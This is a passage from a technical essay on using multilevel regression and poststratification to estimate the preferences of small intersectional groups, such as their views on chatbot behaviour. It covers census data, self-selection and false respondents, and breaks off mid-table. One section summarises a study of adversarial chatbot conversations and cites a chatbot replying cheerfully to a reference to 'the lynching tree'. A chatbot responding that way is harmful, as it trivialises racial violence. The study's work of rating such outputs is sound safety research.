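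Warshaw and Rodden also tested which parts of the model improved its estimates. A version with only race, gender and education usually beat the direct estimates, but it did worse on privatizing social security because those attributes were weak predictors of people's opinions. Adding district and state predictors, such as income and religiosity, substantially improved the estimates on every issue. With those included, individual demographics usually helped only slightly. On the minimum wage and social security, a district's presidential vote alone tracked opinion slightly better than MRP did unless the sample had 30,000 people.

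Pew Research Center also found that, in online polls, the choice of variables used to adjust the sample mattered more than the statistical method, and that adding political variables to the demographic ones improved accuracy.

### Interactions and machine learning

The 89 questions became the standard test for new models in many papers on MRP. Goplerud used them to compare multilevel models with machine-learning methods. In a much-cited result, a 2019 study by Bisbee had reported that Bayesian additive regression trees reduced the average error by about 20 to 30 per cent compared with ordinary MRP. Goplerud discovered that the study's code had added random noise to the MRP estimates. With the code corrected, the trees were only slightly better, and Goplerud and Bisbee published a correction together in 2022.

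Goplerud also tested whether interactions are worth including. He combined the predictions of several models, choosing the weights by how well the combination predicted held-out answers. A multilevel model with interactions received the largest weight once the sample exceeded 1,500 people, and more than 40 per cent at 5,000 or more. When he also included simpler models, they received more weight in small samples and less in large ones, which makes sense because a model needs more data to use interactions well. But the extra interactions were between age, education, state and a combined variable for gender and race, all of which have many more respondents than the smallest groups in PRISM.

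The truth in these comparisons was always a state's average, so they can't settle which method is best at estimating an individual cell.

### Seat forecasts in British elections

British elections allow MRP estimates to be checked against results in hundreds of constituencies. In 2017, the polling company YouGov's MRP model correctly indicated that no party would win a majority, while most conventional polls suggested a Conservative one. The model picked the winner in about 93 per cent of constituencies, compared with about 89 per cent for a prediction that every seat would stay with the same party.

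The later record is more mixed:

| Election | Forecaster | Conservative seats forecast | Conservative seats won |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | YouGov | 302 | 317 |
| 2019 | YouGov | 339 | 365 |
| 2024 | More in Common | 126 | 121 |
| 2024 | YouGov | 102 | 121 |
| 2024 | Survation | 64 | 121 |
| 2024 | Savanta, two weeks before the vote | 53 | 121 |

In 2024, four companies used MRP on the same electorate and got answers that differed by more than a factor of two. Part of the gap reflects timing, but the companies also modelled turnout, undecided voters and the geography of each party's support differently, and MRP doesn't settle how to model these. In 2025, YouGov forecast 84 seats for Labor in Australia, but Labor won 94.

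In 2024, the models tended to make a party's support too even across the country, a familiar effect of pooling, so they underestimated it in its strongest seats. YouGov spread the estimates out again with a correction it called unwinding. It could do this because earlier election results showed how much party support varies between constituencies. No comparable data exist on how much opinion varies between gay Muslims, straight Muslims and gay atheists.

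### Demographic groups within states

Ghitza and Gelman (2013), in *Deep Interactions with MRP*, came closer to studying intersectional groups by estimating turnout and vote choice in the 2004 and 2008 presidential elections for groups defined by several demographic and geographic characteristics at once. Trangucci, Ali and colleagues (2018), in *Voting patterns in 2016*, did something similar with YouGov polls. They found that the gap between men's and women's votes in 2016 grew with age, and that in most states it was larger at the lowest and highest levels of education.

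These findings are plausible, but the secret ballot makes most of them impossible to check directly. Officials can report how Ohio voted, but not how Ohio's women over 65 without a degree voted. Researchers can adjust the estimates to add up to Ohio's result. This corrects the overall level but doesn't confirm the differences between groups, because many different sets of group votes would add up to the same total. Turnout is easier to check than vote choice, because public voter files record who voted and some states also record race.

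Researchers can at least check whether another survey produces the same pattern. FORRT's *Deep Interactions with MRP*, an entry in an atlas of replication studies, lists one such attempt by Lei and colleagues (2017) and classes the outcome as mixed. In a preregistered analysis, they reproduced the general relationship between income and voting in 2008, with some differences in particular states. The agreement is reassuring about the broad pattern, although two surveys analysed with similar models could share the same error. The differences appeared in the kind of local detail that interests someone studying a small group.

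### Intersectional groups in health research

Multilevel analysis of individual heterogeneity and discriminatory accuracy (MAIHDA) is a method designed for intersections. Health researchers use it to study how outcomes such as blood pressure vary across combinations of gender, ethnicity, income and other characteristics. Each combination is a stratum, or cell. MAIHDA estimates a partially pooled effect for each stratum, much as MRP does for each area.

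Researchers fit two models. The first has only an overall average and the stratum effects:

y = μ + u(stratum) + e

Here u is the difference between a stratum's average and the overall average, with variance σᵤ², and e is the difference between a person and their stratum, with variance σₑ². The share of all the variation that lies between strata is

σᵤ² / (σᵤ² + σₑ²)

The second model adds a separate effect for each attribute. If the variance between strata, σᵤ², falls from A in the first model to B in the second, the additive effects account for (A − B) / A of that variance and interactions account for the rest.

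Suppose the share of people who want a chatbot's opinion on a family quarrel varies between strata, with a variance of 0.02 between strata and 0.24 within them. About 8 per cent of the variation is then between strata and 92 per cent is among people in the same stratum. If adding the separate effects reduces the variance between strata to 0.0064, they explain 68 per cent of it and interactions explain the other 32 per cent. The remaining variance of 0.0064 corresponds to a typical deviation of 8 points, as in the earlier examples.

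MAIHDA is useful for finding out whether interactions matter much in general, but a percentage like this can mislead anyone interested in one group. Even if interactions accounted for only 5 per cent of the differences between strata, a few strata could still be far from their predictions. Estimating the percentage precisely also takes a lot of data, and 1,500 people spread over 720 strata are too few.

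#### Simulations of small strata

Simulations let researchers check MAIHDA against strata whose true averages they have set themselves. A conventional analysis that tests 720 interactions separately at the usual 5 per cent level would report about 36 of them even if none existed. In *Using Shrinkage in Multilevel Models to Understand Intersectionality*, Bell, Holman and Jones (2019) found that MAIHDA greatly reduces such false discoveries because it pulls the effects of poorly sampled strata towards zero. This also makes MAIHDA likely to miss a real interaction in a small stratum.

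Mahendran, Lizotte and Bauer (2022), in *Describing Intersectional Health Outcomes*, used simulations to compare MAIHDA with simple averages for each intersection, regression with interactions, and several methods based on decision trees. When there were many intersections and relatively small samples, MAIHDA, random forests and one type of single tree gave the most accurate averages. In large samples, nearly all the methods performed about equally well. This is good evidence for pooling across strata as a default. But the result describes overall accuracy, and it depends on the simulated interactions resembling real ones. A simulation can't show how well a method handles a small group with a unique conflict unless it includes such a group.

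### The accuracy of AI systems for small subgroups

Computer scientists face a similar problem when they check whether an AI system works equally well for everyone. A test set may include plenty of women and plenty of older people but only a few older Asian women. Herlihy, Truong and colleagues fitted a regression that shares information between subgroups with attributes in common (*A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups*, 2024). On two public datasets and several partly simulated ones, the regression estimated performance more accurately than averaging each subgroup separately, especially for very small subgroups.

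Khodak, Mackey and colleagues (2024) developed a related method in *SureMap*. It pulls each subgroup's average towards a prediction based on the subgroup's attributes, and chooses how strongly to pull by using Stein's technique for estimating the expected squared error from the data. It can also use results from other organizations that have tested the same AI system on their own users. The method was more accurate than several competing methods. A developer could use a method like this to estimate how often a reward model agrees with the choices of people in a small subgroup.

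These results may not carry over to estimates of a group's values. A system's accuracy for a subgroup may depend on things the subgroup shares with others, such as photo quality or prompt length, whereas an unusual preference may have no counterpart in any other group. Both methods also aim for low error across all subgroups together rather than for each one.

### What carries over to religion, gender and sexuality

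States have several advantages over cells such as non-binary Muslims born in the UK, the most important being a good predictor, such as a past vote. On the 13 cultural questions, Buttice and Highton's state-level predictors explained an average of 63 per cent of the variation between states, compared with 31 per cent on the other questions. If groups typically differ by 8 points, explaining 63 per cent of the variation reduces the unexplained spread to about 5 points, while explaining 31 per cent reduces it to between 6 and 7.

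State estimates also benefit because errors across a state's many cells can cancel out, which doesn't help with an estimate for a single cell. Pollsters can also check their constituency estimates against the results soon afterward, as YouGov has after each election, and improve the model before the next one. There is no comparable result for checking an estimate of whether gay Muslims want chatbots to mention religion when answering their questions about relationships.

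Because of these differences, MRP's successes with states are weak evidence about how well it works for small intersectional groups, but its failures are more informative. MRP sometimes did badly even with 1,500 respondents, a complete population table and predictors that political scientists had refined for years, so it would be surprising if it did consistently better for cells without those advantages. Its accuracy probably varies between questions for these groups too, so a good result on how polite a chatbot should be wouldn't justify trusting the same model's estimates on abortion.

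### Hiding respondents and recovering their answers

Researchers can still test a model on personal attributes by choosing a cell with plenty of respondents and pretending that it has few. The procedure would be as follows:

1. Choose cells that have at least 100 respondents in a large survey.
2. Remove nearly all of a cell's respondents from the data, leaving perhaps four, or none to imitate an empty cell.
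3. Fit the model to the remaining data and record its estimate and 95 per cent range for the cell.
4. Compare the estimate with the average of the hidden respondents.
5. Repeat with different cells, questions and random choices of which respondents to leave in.

No existing survey is ideal for testing these estimates. The Pew polls in OpinionQA record religion, and the largest has an average of 64 people in each combination of region, sex, age and race, so many cells should have more than 100. But most of the questions aren't about AI. Zhang and colleagues commissioned a YouGov survey of 15,000 people about AI responses, with about 5,000 answers per prompt. Splitting these by five countries, two genders and three age groups would leave about 167 answers in an average cell, but the reported demographic details don't include religion or sexuality. Using both sources would be better than relying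 on either alone.

#### Making the test hard enough

Hiding only the target cell would make the test too easy. If a researcher hides almost all the Black Catholic women in a Pew poll but keeps hundreds of other Black people and thousands of other Catholics and women, the model can estimate the separate effects very precisely, which it couldn't do for the smallest groups in PRISM. To imitate PRISM's non-binary Muslims, the researcher should cut the total sample to about 1,500 and keep only about 31 people with one of the chosen attributes, about 21 with the other, and nobody with both.

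The researcher must allow for error in the benchmark too. If a cell has 96 hidden respondents and about 40 per cent of them say yes, their average has a standard error of 5 points. Suppose the estimates typically differ from such averages by 9 points. Squared errors add, so the typical error of the estimates themselves is

√(9² − 5²) = 7.5 points

The same correction applies to the ranges. An empty cell with a predicted range of 24 to 56 per cent has a margin of 16 points. Combining this with the benchmark's margin of about 10 points in the same way gives a margin of about 19 points, so the estimate would count as a miss only if it differed from the hidden respondents' average by more than that.

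It takes many cells to tell whether the ranges are reliable. With 20 independent cells and true coverage of 95 per cent, four or more misses would occur less than 2 per cent of the time, so four misses would be strong evidence of a problem. But if true coverage were only 80 per cent, this test would detect the problem just 59 per cent of the time. Adding questions helps less than adding independent cells, because a group that is unusual on one question may be unusual on related ones.

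#### Choosing cells that resemble the target

A model could do very well on a test of 200 ordinary cells, but the test might not show how it handles the groups most likely to break its assumptions. Cells with many respondents may also be less unusual than those with few. Researchers should therefore include well-sampled groups whose members face a conflict, such as Catholic Democrats, whose church and party take opposing positions on abortion. They should choose these groups before looking at the answers and report the results separately.

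This test doesn't prove anything about gay Muslims, who may resolve a conflict differently. The hidden respondents also came from the same survey as the others, so the test can't show whether people who took part differ from those who didn't. But it can show that a model's ranges are too narrow. If the 95 per cent ranges missed the truth for half of the conflicted groups that could be checked, researchers would have no good reason to rely on the model's ranges for a group that couldn't be.

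## Population counts, self-selection and misreported identity

Testing a model on held-out respondents measures how well it predicts their answers. Such tests can't show whether the population count for each cell is correct, whether a cell's respondents resemble its other members, or whether the respondents belong to the group at all. All three are harder to establish for gay or non-binary Muslims than for residents of Ohio.

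### Why separate totals aren't enough

Poststratification weights each cell's prediction by the number of people in that cell. A model that includes religion, country of birth, gender and sexuality therefore needs joint counts, such as the number of people who are Muslim, born in the UK, non-binary and gay. These can't be calculated from separate totals for Muslims and gay people.

A cell's population count cancels out of the estimate for that cell alone, but it affects the estimate for a group that contains several cells. Suppose a researcher wants to know what share of people who are lesbian, gay, bisexual or of another minority orientation (LGB+) would like a chatbot to leave religion out of relationship advice, and the model predicts 70 per cent for those with no religion and 40 per cent for everyone else. According to the Office for National Statistics, 62.8 per cent of LGB+ people in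 the 2021 census of England and Wales reported no religion, compared with 35.7 per cent of all people aged 16 and over. Weighting the predictions by the LGB+ figure gives an estimate of 59 per cent, whereas a researcher who had only the figure for the whole population would get 51 per cent.

### Official counts in the UK

In the 2021 census, the Office for National Statistics (ONS) collected everyone's country of birth and included a voluntary question on religion. For the first time, it also asked people aged 16 and over voluntary questions about their sexual orientation and gender identity. The ONS publishes a table of sexual orientation by religion, and another, made at a user's request, that combines both with 19 ethnic groups.

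In the results reported by the Jersey Evening Post, 1.4 per cent of the 2.7 million Muslims identified as LGB+, which is roughly 38,000 people. Among the 17.4 million people with no religion, the share was 5.6 per cent.

These counts are far better than anything a preference dataset could supply, but about 3.6 million people skipped the question on sexual orientation, more than twice as many as identified as LGB+. One person often completes the form for a whole household and may not know everyone's orientation. Kieran Bohan, who directs a network of communities for LGBT+ Christians, suggests in the BBC's *LGBT+ people drawn to minority religions* that this is more likely in households where faith plays a large role. The figure for Muslims may therefore partly reflect what people tell their families.

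The ONS also alters some data to protect privacy. It swaps unusual households with similar ones nearby and makes small changes to some counts, so four people may appear in a table as three or five. These changes make no practical difference to a count of 38,000, but they could matter a lot for the smallest cells.

#### Doubts about the gender identity data

The gender identity figures are much weaker. People answered "yes" or "no" to whether the gender they identified with was the same as their sex registered at birth, and those who answered "no" could write in their identity. About 0.54 per cent of people aged 16 and over said "no". The Office for National Statistics (2025) later concluded that some of them had probably misunderstood the question, especially people who didn't speak English well. Scotland's 2022 census form had a simpler question, which defined "trans" and gave examples,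 and the results there show no such pattern:

| Main language and command of English | Recorded as trans, England and Wales | Recorded as trans, Scotland |
|---|---|---|
| English (or Welsh in Wales) | 0.42% | 0.43% |
| Another language, speaks English well or very well | 1.48% | 0.65% |
| Another language, speaks English badly or not at all | 2.24% | 0.47% |

The ONS then sorted the "no" answers by how clear they were. Only 32 per cent included a written answer that clearly indicated a trans identity. Another 45 per cent had no written answer, and 23 per cent had one that matched the person's recorded sex, such as a male respondent who wrote "man". Some of these unclear answers came from trans people, but the ONS can't tell how many.

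The census recorded nearly 40,000 Muslims as having a gender different from their sex at birth, but more than 90 per cent of these "no" answers were unclear. If all the unclear answers were mistakes, the true number would be below 4,000.

The ONS advises against using its trans estimates for Muslims, Hindus and Sikhs, and against using its estimate of the number of non-binary people. Both warnings apply to non-binary Muslims born in the UK. There is also no count for the whole UK, because Northern Ireland's 2021 census had no gender identity question, as the Office for Statistics Regulation notes. Its *Review of statistics on gender identity* (2024) reports that the ONS asked in September 2024 for its estimates to lose their status as accredited official statistics.

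The ONS is still confident about the overall size of the trans population, around one person in 200, and about how it varies with age and sexual orientation. The next census is due in 2031. Mary Gregory of the ONS expects the results of a consultation on its topics in late 2026 and a large test in March 2027.

### Official counts in the United States and elsewhere

American researchers have much less data to work with. A 1976 law bars the Census Bureau from compelling anyone to disclose their religious beliefs, and the census has no question on religion. The 2020 census offered only "male" and "female" as options for sex and had no question about sexual orientation. People could record same-sex relationships within a household, but these records miss anyone who is single or lives apart from their partner.

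The situation has worsened since January 2025, when President Trump signed Executive Order 14168. It directs federal agencies to record sex only as male or female and to stop collecting data on gender identity. *Removal of Sexual Orientation and Gender Identity from Federal Data Collections* (Bouton and Redfield, 2026) identified about 360 federal data collections that removed at least one item on these subjects within a year, including 36 national surveys. Most of the removals concerned gender identity. At least 60 collections also dropped items on sexual orientation, which the order didn't require.

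The most serious loss for population tables may be the questions on sexual orientation and gender identity that the Census Bureau was testing for its American Community Survey but never adopted. The survey goes to about 3.5 million addresses a year and could have supplied joint counts with age, ethnicity, education and place of birth. Medina (2026) writes in *LGBTQ Data at the Census Bureau* that the bureau halted its research on gender identity questions. Medina works for an advocacy group, but the bureau's former director gives a similar account in WBHM's *Census Bureau stopped work on data for protecting trans rights*.

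The 2030 census seems unlikely to fill the gap. Davis (2026) reports in *New US Census Rules May Require Trans Americans to Disclose Birth Sex* that the administration has proposed questions on biological sex.

Researchers can instead estimate joint counts from large surveys. Pew Research Center's 2023–24 Religious Landscape Study surveyed nearly 37,000 American adults. If 1 per cent of them were Muslim, and 5 per cent of those Muslims were gay or bisexual, the sample would include only about 18 gay or bisexual Muslims. A population table based on the survey would therefore also have sparse cells.

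Some other countries have recently added questions about sexual orientation and gender identity to their censuses. Australia first asked them in August 2026, according to the Associated Press report *Australia adds optional gender identity and sexual orientation questions to census* (2026). The same census asked about religion, so officials should eventually be able to publish joint counts. All three questions were optional. New Zealand asked similar questions in 2023 and Canada in 2026.

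India's official data are less detailed. The Hindustan Times' *Census 2027 to also include transgender-headed households, Rajya Sabha told* reports that officials planned to record the head of each household as male, female or transgender in the 2027 census. This covers only one person per household. In 2011, officials recorded the sex of 487,803 people as "other".

Many countries have no official figures on sexuality. In Kenya, Pakistan and Bangladesh, where sex between men is a crime, a census question would be unlikely to produce reliable ones. Borrowing a rate from another country, such as the 1.4 per cent for British Muslims, would mean guessing both how many people are gay and how many would say so. It would be safer to calculate the group's estimate with several assumed counts and report how much it changes.

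### Building a joint table from separate totals

The simplest way to fill in missing joint counts is to assume that the attributes are independent. Since 3.2 per cent of people in England and Wales identified as LGB+, a researcher would assume that 3.2 per cent of each religious group did. The census figures show how far off this can be:

| Religion | People aged 16 and over | LGB+ people if independent | LGB+ people in the census |
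|---|---|---|---|
| No religion | 17.4 million | 560,000 | 965,000 |
| Christian | 23.6 million | 760,000 | 400,000 |
| Muslim | 2.7 million | 86,000 | 38,000 |
| Hindu | 823,000 | 26,000 | 14,400 |
| Buddhist | 246,000 | 7,900 | 18,000 |
| Jewish | 214,000 | 6,800 | 9,600 |

Assuming that religion and sexuality are independent gives more than twice the actual number of LGB+ Muslims and less than half the actual number of LGB+ Buddhists. The same assumption is even less accurate for sexuality and gender identity. The ONS found that 5.78 per cent of LGB+ people were trans, over ten times the rate in the whole population, and it considers this association reliable.

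Adding another attribute can increase the errors. LGB+ people and Muslims are both younger than average, so a researcher who assumed independence within each age group would overestimate the number of LGB+ Muslims even more than one who ignored age.

#### Raking

A researcher can instead take the association between attributes from a survey. Raking starts with the survey's table of religion by sexuality. The researcher scales the rows so that the totals for each religion match the census, then scales the columns so that the totals for each sexuality match, and repeats both steps until both sets of totals match at once.

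These steps change the size of every cell but not the odds ratio, which here is the odds that a Muslim is LGB+ divided by the odds for everyone else. If the survey has the right odds ratio, raking gives the right joint count, even if the survey has far too many LGB+ people.

Unfortunately, the odds ratio depends heavily on the smallest cell. Suppose a survey has 100 Muslims and 1,900 other people, and 190 of the others are LGB+. The following table shows the result of raking this survey to the census totals:

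| LGB+ Muslims in the survey | Estimated number in England and Wales |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 17,000 |
| 4 | 34,000 |
| 8 | 69,000 |

The census odds ratio implies that the survey would have four or five LGB+ Muslims on average, but it could easily have two or eight by chance. If it had none, raking would leave the count at zero, because it only multiplies existing counts.

#### Synthetic tables in MRP

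*Extending the Use and Prediction Precision of Subnational Public Opinion Estimation* (Leemann and Wasserfallen, 2017) adapts MRP to use synthetic joint tables. The simple version multiplies the separate totals for each attribute, and an adjusted version uses survey data to estimate how the attributes are associated. In simulations and in tests on American and Swiss data, synthetic tables usually worked as well as real ones with the same predictors. Synthetic tables did better when researchers could use them to add useful predictors that the real tables lacked.

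This is encouraging for regional opinion, but regions are an unusually easy case. Officials publish each region's totals for characteristics such as age and education. If a model adds the effects of these characteristics in percentage points, the region's average depends only on those totals, so the joint counts make no difference. If the model adds effects on the logit scale, the joint counts usually make a small difference.

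For LGB+ people, the equivalent totals would be the shares who are Muslim, Christian or non-religious. Assuming that religion and sexual orientation are independent means inventing those shares, and this caused an error of eight points in the relationship advice example. Leemann and Wasserfallen's results for regions aren't evidence that a synthetic table would work well here.

### Matching gender in surveys to sex in censuses

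Population tables often record sex as male or female, while a survey may ask about gender and offer more options. Kennedy, Khanna and colleagues (2020) discuss several ways to deal with the mismatch in *Using Sex and Gender in Survey Adjustment*:

- Researchers can leave out respondents who don't describe themselves as men or women.
- They can assign each of these respondents to one of the census categories, either at random or with a statistical model.
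- They can keep the survey's gender categories and estimate how many people in the population belong to each.

How researchers handle non-binary respondents has little effect on national averages because the group is small, but it greatly affects estimates of what non-binary people want. Leaving them out, as Kirk and colleagues did when they matched PRISM samples to the census, makes such an estimate impossible. Assigning them to "male" or "female" throughout the analysis hides any difference between them and everyone else and overrides how they described themselves. Researchers can limit these problems by using the assigned sex only for weighting and keeping the original answer in the regression.

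Estimating the gender counts keeps non-binary people in the population table, but it requires a reliable source. In England and Wales, 0.06 per cent of people aged 16 and over were recorded as non-binary, compared with 0.20 per cent in Scotland. In England and Wales, the first rate gives about 29,000 non-binary people, while Scotland's rate would mean about 97,000. Kennedy and colleagues don't recommend one method for every survey because each has ethical and statistical drawbacks.

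### When respondents differ from the rest of their cell

Even a perfect population table can't correct an estimate if a cell's respondents hold different views from its other members. There are good reasons to expect such differences in the groups discussed here.

#### Language and willingness to disclose

PRISM and Community Alignment both required participants to know some English. Muslims who don't speak English may want different things from a chatbot, but neither dataset contains their views. Giving more weight to older respondents or recent migrants might help if language is the only difference between participants and non-participants, but it can't show how people who don't speak English differ from English speakers of the same age and background.

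People also choose whether to reveal an identity. The Open Table Network's *Census* cites a 2017 survey by the charity Stonewall in which 32 per cent of lesbian, gay and bisexual people of faith weren't open about their orientation with anyone in their faith community. Some might still disclose it in an anonymous survey, while others would say they were straight or skip the question.

Suppose none of that 32 per cent disclosed. If 60 per cent of those who did wanted the chatbot to leave religion out of its advice, but only 30 per cent of those who didn't, the true share would be

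0.68 × 60 + 0.32 × 30 = 50 per cent

The survey result would be 60. The difference could also be in the opposite direction, because someone who has to hide their orientation from a religious family may be more eager to avoid religious advice than someone whose family accepts them.

Where disclosure is dangerous, the people who disclose their identity are probably even less typical of their group. A gay man in Kenya has good reason to doubt that a foreign company will keep his answer private. Those who do answer may be wealthier, more used to being open, or already living abroad. A dataset could then describe gay Kenyan emigrants fairly well but gay people in Kenya poorly. Favoring participants who live in their country of birth, as PRISM did, reduces the number of emigrants but doesn't make it safer to answer.

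#### When the opinion affects who answers

Reweighting can correct for a recorded attribute that affects who takes part, such as age, but it doesn't work if people's willingness to answer depends on the opinion being measured.

Suppose a cell of 10,000 people divides evenly on whether chatbots should mention religious teachings about same-sex couples. Those who object feel strongly about it, so 3 per cent of them take part in the survey, compared with 1 per cent of the others. The survey would then include 150 people who object and 50 who don't, giving an estimate that 75 per cent of the cell objects.

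All 200 respondents belong to the same cell, so poststratification gives them the same weight and the estimate stays at 75 per cent. Recruiting more people in the same way would not change the estimate.

Correcting the estimate would require knowing how much more likely objectors were to take part than non-objectors, which the survey data cannot show. If both were equally likely, 75 per cent would be correct. If objectors were twice as likely, the true share would be 60 per cent, and if they were six times as likely, it would be 33 per cent.

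Researchers can sometimes reduce self-selection bias by asking about likely causes of self-selection, such as how often people attend religious services or whether their family knows their sexual orientation. Adding the answers to the model helps only if they account for the difference between respondents and others in the cell. Poststratification would also require knowing how many people in the cell would give each answer, and no census records whether someone's family knows they are gay.

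### False members of rare groups

Some people recorded as members of a small group don't belong to it. They may have misread a question, ticked the wrong box, answered at random or claimed an identity as a joke. Rare errors like these barely affect the results for a large group but can badly distort them for a tiny one.

Suppose 10,000 people take a survey and 20 of them truly belong to a group. All 20 tick the right box, but so do 0.5 per cent of the other 9,980, which is about 50 people. The group then appears to have 70 members, of whom 50 are false. The same rate of mistakes does much less harm to larger groups:

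| True members among 10,000 respondents | False members | Share of apparent members who are false |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 45 | 4% |
| 100 | 50 | 33% |
| 20 | 50 | 71% |
| 5 | 50 | 91% |

Errors in reporting a single attribute can make much of the data for a small intersectional group wrong. Suppose a survey includes 1,000 Muslims, of whom 0.2 per cent, or two people, are non-binary. If 0.5 per cent of the other Muslims tick "non-binary" by mistake, the data will show seven non-binary Muslims, five of them misclassified.

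The English and Welsh census seems to have had a similar problem. Among people who spoke English poorly or not at all, 2.24 per cent were recorded as trans, compared with 0.47 per cent in Scotland. If the true rate in England and Wales is close to the Scottish figure, roughly four in five of the "no" answers that led to these people being recorded as trans were mistakes.

#### How false members change the estimate

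Suppose 80 per cent of the 20 true members want a chatbot to offer a direct opinion, and the 50 false members resemble the general population, where 40 per cent do. The apparent group's average is

(20 × 80 + 50 × 40) / 70 = 51 per cent

The group's actual members differ from the population by 40 points, but the data show a difference of 11. A multilevel model would then pull this estimate even closer to the model's prediction. Some of the apparent evidence that an intersectional group is much like everyone else may therefore come from respondents who don't belong to it.

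A larger sample would contain more false members as well as more true ones. With 100,000 respondents, the apparent group would have about 700 people, and its average would have a margin of error of less than four points but would still be wrong at 51.

People who falsely report belonging to a group don't always resemble the general population. Pew Research Center, in *Assessing the Risks to Online Polls From Bogus Respondents* (2020), found that people who answer insincerely tend to choose positive answers whatever the question. If they were counted in a small group, they would make it look unusually favourable on questions where "yes" is rare.

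#### Evidence from online panels and election research

Pew classed as bogus between 4 and 7 per cent of respondents in the opt-in samples it examined, compared with 1 per cent in panels recruited from random samples of addresses. If 5 per cent of respondents are bogus and one in ten of them claims a rare identity, those claims alone produce the 0.5 per cent in the example.

Bogus respondents are more common in some groups than in others. In *Online opt-in polls can produce misleading results* (2024), Pew reported that 12 per cent of opt-in respondents under 30 claimed to be licensed to operate a nuclear submarine. It also examined a widely reported opt-in poll in which about 20 per cent of young Americans agreed that the Holocaust was a myth. When Pew asked its own randomly recruited panel the same question, 3 per cent agreed.

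Pew suggests that some people may claim to be young or Hispanic to get past screening questions and earn a reward. The same could happen in a paid study that advertises for non-binary Muslims. The participants in PRISM and similar datasets were volunteers recruited online, although Prolific's checks on its workers may make its samples better than the ones Pew tested.

A dispute about American elections shows how misleading the results can be. In 2014, Richman, Chattha and Earnest used a very large internet survey, the Cooperative Congressional Election Study, to argue that some non-citizens vote illegally. Their evidence came from a few hundred respondents who said they weren't citizens.

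Ansolabehere, Luks and Schaffner (2015), who worked on the survey, replied in *The perils of cherry picking low frequency events in large sample surveys*. They imagined a sample of 19,500 citizens and 500 non-citizens in which 0.1 per cent of the citizens ticked the wrong box, so that about 20 citizens appeared to be non-citizens. If 70 per cent of those citizens voted, the survey would show 14 non-citizen voters, almost 3 per cent of the apparent non-citizens, even if no real non-citizen had voted.

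The researchers could check people's answers because about 19,000 people had taken the survey in both 2010 and 2012. Of these, 85 said both times that they weren't citizens, and 56 changed their answer. Some of the 56 could have become citizens in between, but 20 had changed their answer from citizen to non-citizen, which is very unlikely to be true. The researchers looked for official records of voting in 2010 among the 85 consistent non-citizens and found none.

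#### Checking who belongs to the group

Asking about identity twice, some time apart, is an easy way to catch accidental errors. If the 0.5 per cent of mistakes in the earlier example were independent each time, fewer than one of the 50 false members would remain on average. But jokers and people who want a reward may repeat the false claim, and a real member may have changed how they describe themselves.

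Written answers can help too, as they did for the ONS. Keeping only respondents who gave clear written answers would make the group more reliable, but it would also exclude real members who didn't want to explain themselves. Questions with implausible answers, such as the one about submarines, can identify some insincere respondents without requiring members of a minority to prove who they are.

Researchers who can't identify the false members individually can try assuming different error rates, as the ONS did. In the example with 70 apparent members, the average was 51 per cent, which would be the right estimate if none of them were false. Assuming that false members resemble the general population, the true members' average would be 63 per cent if half of the 70 were false, and 80 per cent if 50 were.

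This correction also magnifies the sampling error. The average for all 70 people has a margin of error of about 12 points. If only 20 of them are real members, the corrected estimate has a margin of about 41 points, even if the researcher knows the error rate and the false members' average exactly.

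## Multilevel models fitted to ratings of AI systems

Since 2023, a few teams have fitted multilevel models to people's ratings of AI systems. Each used only some parts of MRP, usually because it aimed to learn how groups differ or which AI system people prefer, rather than to estimate what one small group wants.

### Safety ratings of chatbot conversations

Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023), in *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety*, analysed 1,340 conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe answer. Between 60 and 104 raters, from a pool of 252 in the United States and India, judged each conversation, which produced 101,286 pairs of a conversation and a rater, or about 400 per person. Raters answered 16 to 24 questions about the chatbot's last reply, covering subjects such as harmful content, bias and misinformation. If they answered "unsafe"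 to any question, the whole rating counted as unsafe.

In one conversation, a person proposes looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot replies cheerfully. Of the 25 White raters, 36 per cent called this unsafe, compared with 70 per cent of the 23 Black raters. The gap is 34 points, with a margin of error of about 27 points.

Homan and colleagues fitted three main models to all the ratings. In simplified form:

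null: rating = rater + conversation

linear: rating = race + gender + age + education + phase + rater + conversation

intersectional: rating = race × (gender + age + education + phase) + rater + conversation

The multiplication sign means the model includes each attribute both on its own and paired with race. Phase is the round of data collection. The third round had only American raters and a new set of conversations, more of which were unsafe.

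Only the rater and conversation terms are partially pooled. The demographic coefficients have a wide prior that is fixed in advance, so the model doesn't estimate how large interactions usually are and doesn't pull the uncertain ones towards zero.

The interactions are also limited to pairs that include race. The models have terms for South Asian women and for young South Asians, but none for young women or for young South Asian women. Homan and colleagues didn't poststratify, so their results describe the raters and not any population. They asked raters about sexual orientation but left it out of the models. Their pool had one non-binary rater and one of another gender, but the models' only gender term compares women with men.

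Some of the reported ratios appear to be for combinations that no rater had. For several pairings, such as the "Other" racial category with the third phase, the ratio is 1.0 with an interval from about 0.04 to 27, which is what one would expect if the estimate came entirely from the prior.

#### How much the interactions improved the fit

Homan and colleagues compared the models by expected log predictive density. This is the sum, over all ratings, of the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the rater's answer when that rating is left out of the fitting. The linear model scored −47,374.0 and the intersectional model scored −47,348.6, where higher is better.

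The intersectional model has 49 more coefficients than the linear model, and its gain is about 25. This means that, on average over roughly 100,000 ratings, it gave the actual answers a probability about 0.03 per cent higher, in relative terms, than the linear model did. There is no standard error for the gain, so it might not be distinguishable from zero. Homan and colleagues acknowledge that the two models had roughly the same predictive power, but argue that the intersectional one gives a more detailed picture.

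The null model scored −56,411.5, but comparing this with the demographic models' scores is probably unfair. The demographic models were fitted without the 44 raters who didn't report their race, and a sum over fewer ratings is automatically closer to zero.

The test is also easier than the one that matters for estimating a group's views. When it leaves out one of a rater's ratings, hundreds of others remain, and the model can use them to estimate how strict that person is. A better test would leave out all of a rater's answers and predict them from the person's demographics alone.

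#### The findings about particular groups

Homan and colleagues report strong interactions between race and gender, especially for South Asian and East Asian women. They also report that education affects safety ratings among Indigenous raters but hardly at all in other groups.

Homan and colleagues' model places each rating on a hidden scale and counts it as unsafe when it passes a threshold. One unit on the scale is the standard deviation of the random variation in a single rating. A term of −0.77, for example, would lower a 20 per cent chance of an "unsafe" rating to about 5 per cent. The researchers exponentiate the terms and present them as odds ratios, but this is correct only for a logit model, and theirs was a probit model, which assumes that the random variation follows a normal distribution. The table below therefore gives the terms on the hidden scale.

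The last column shows what partial pooling might have done if interactions typically had a size of 0.3, which Homan and colleagues class as large. It uses the same kind of pooling weight as before.

| Interaction | Reported estimate | 95% interval | Estimate with pooling |
|---|---|---|---|
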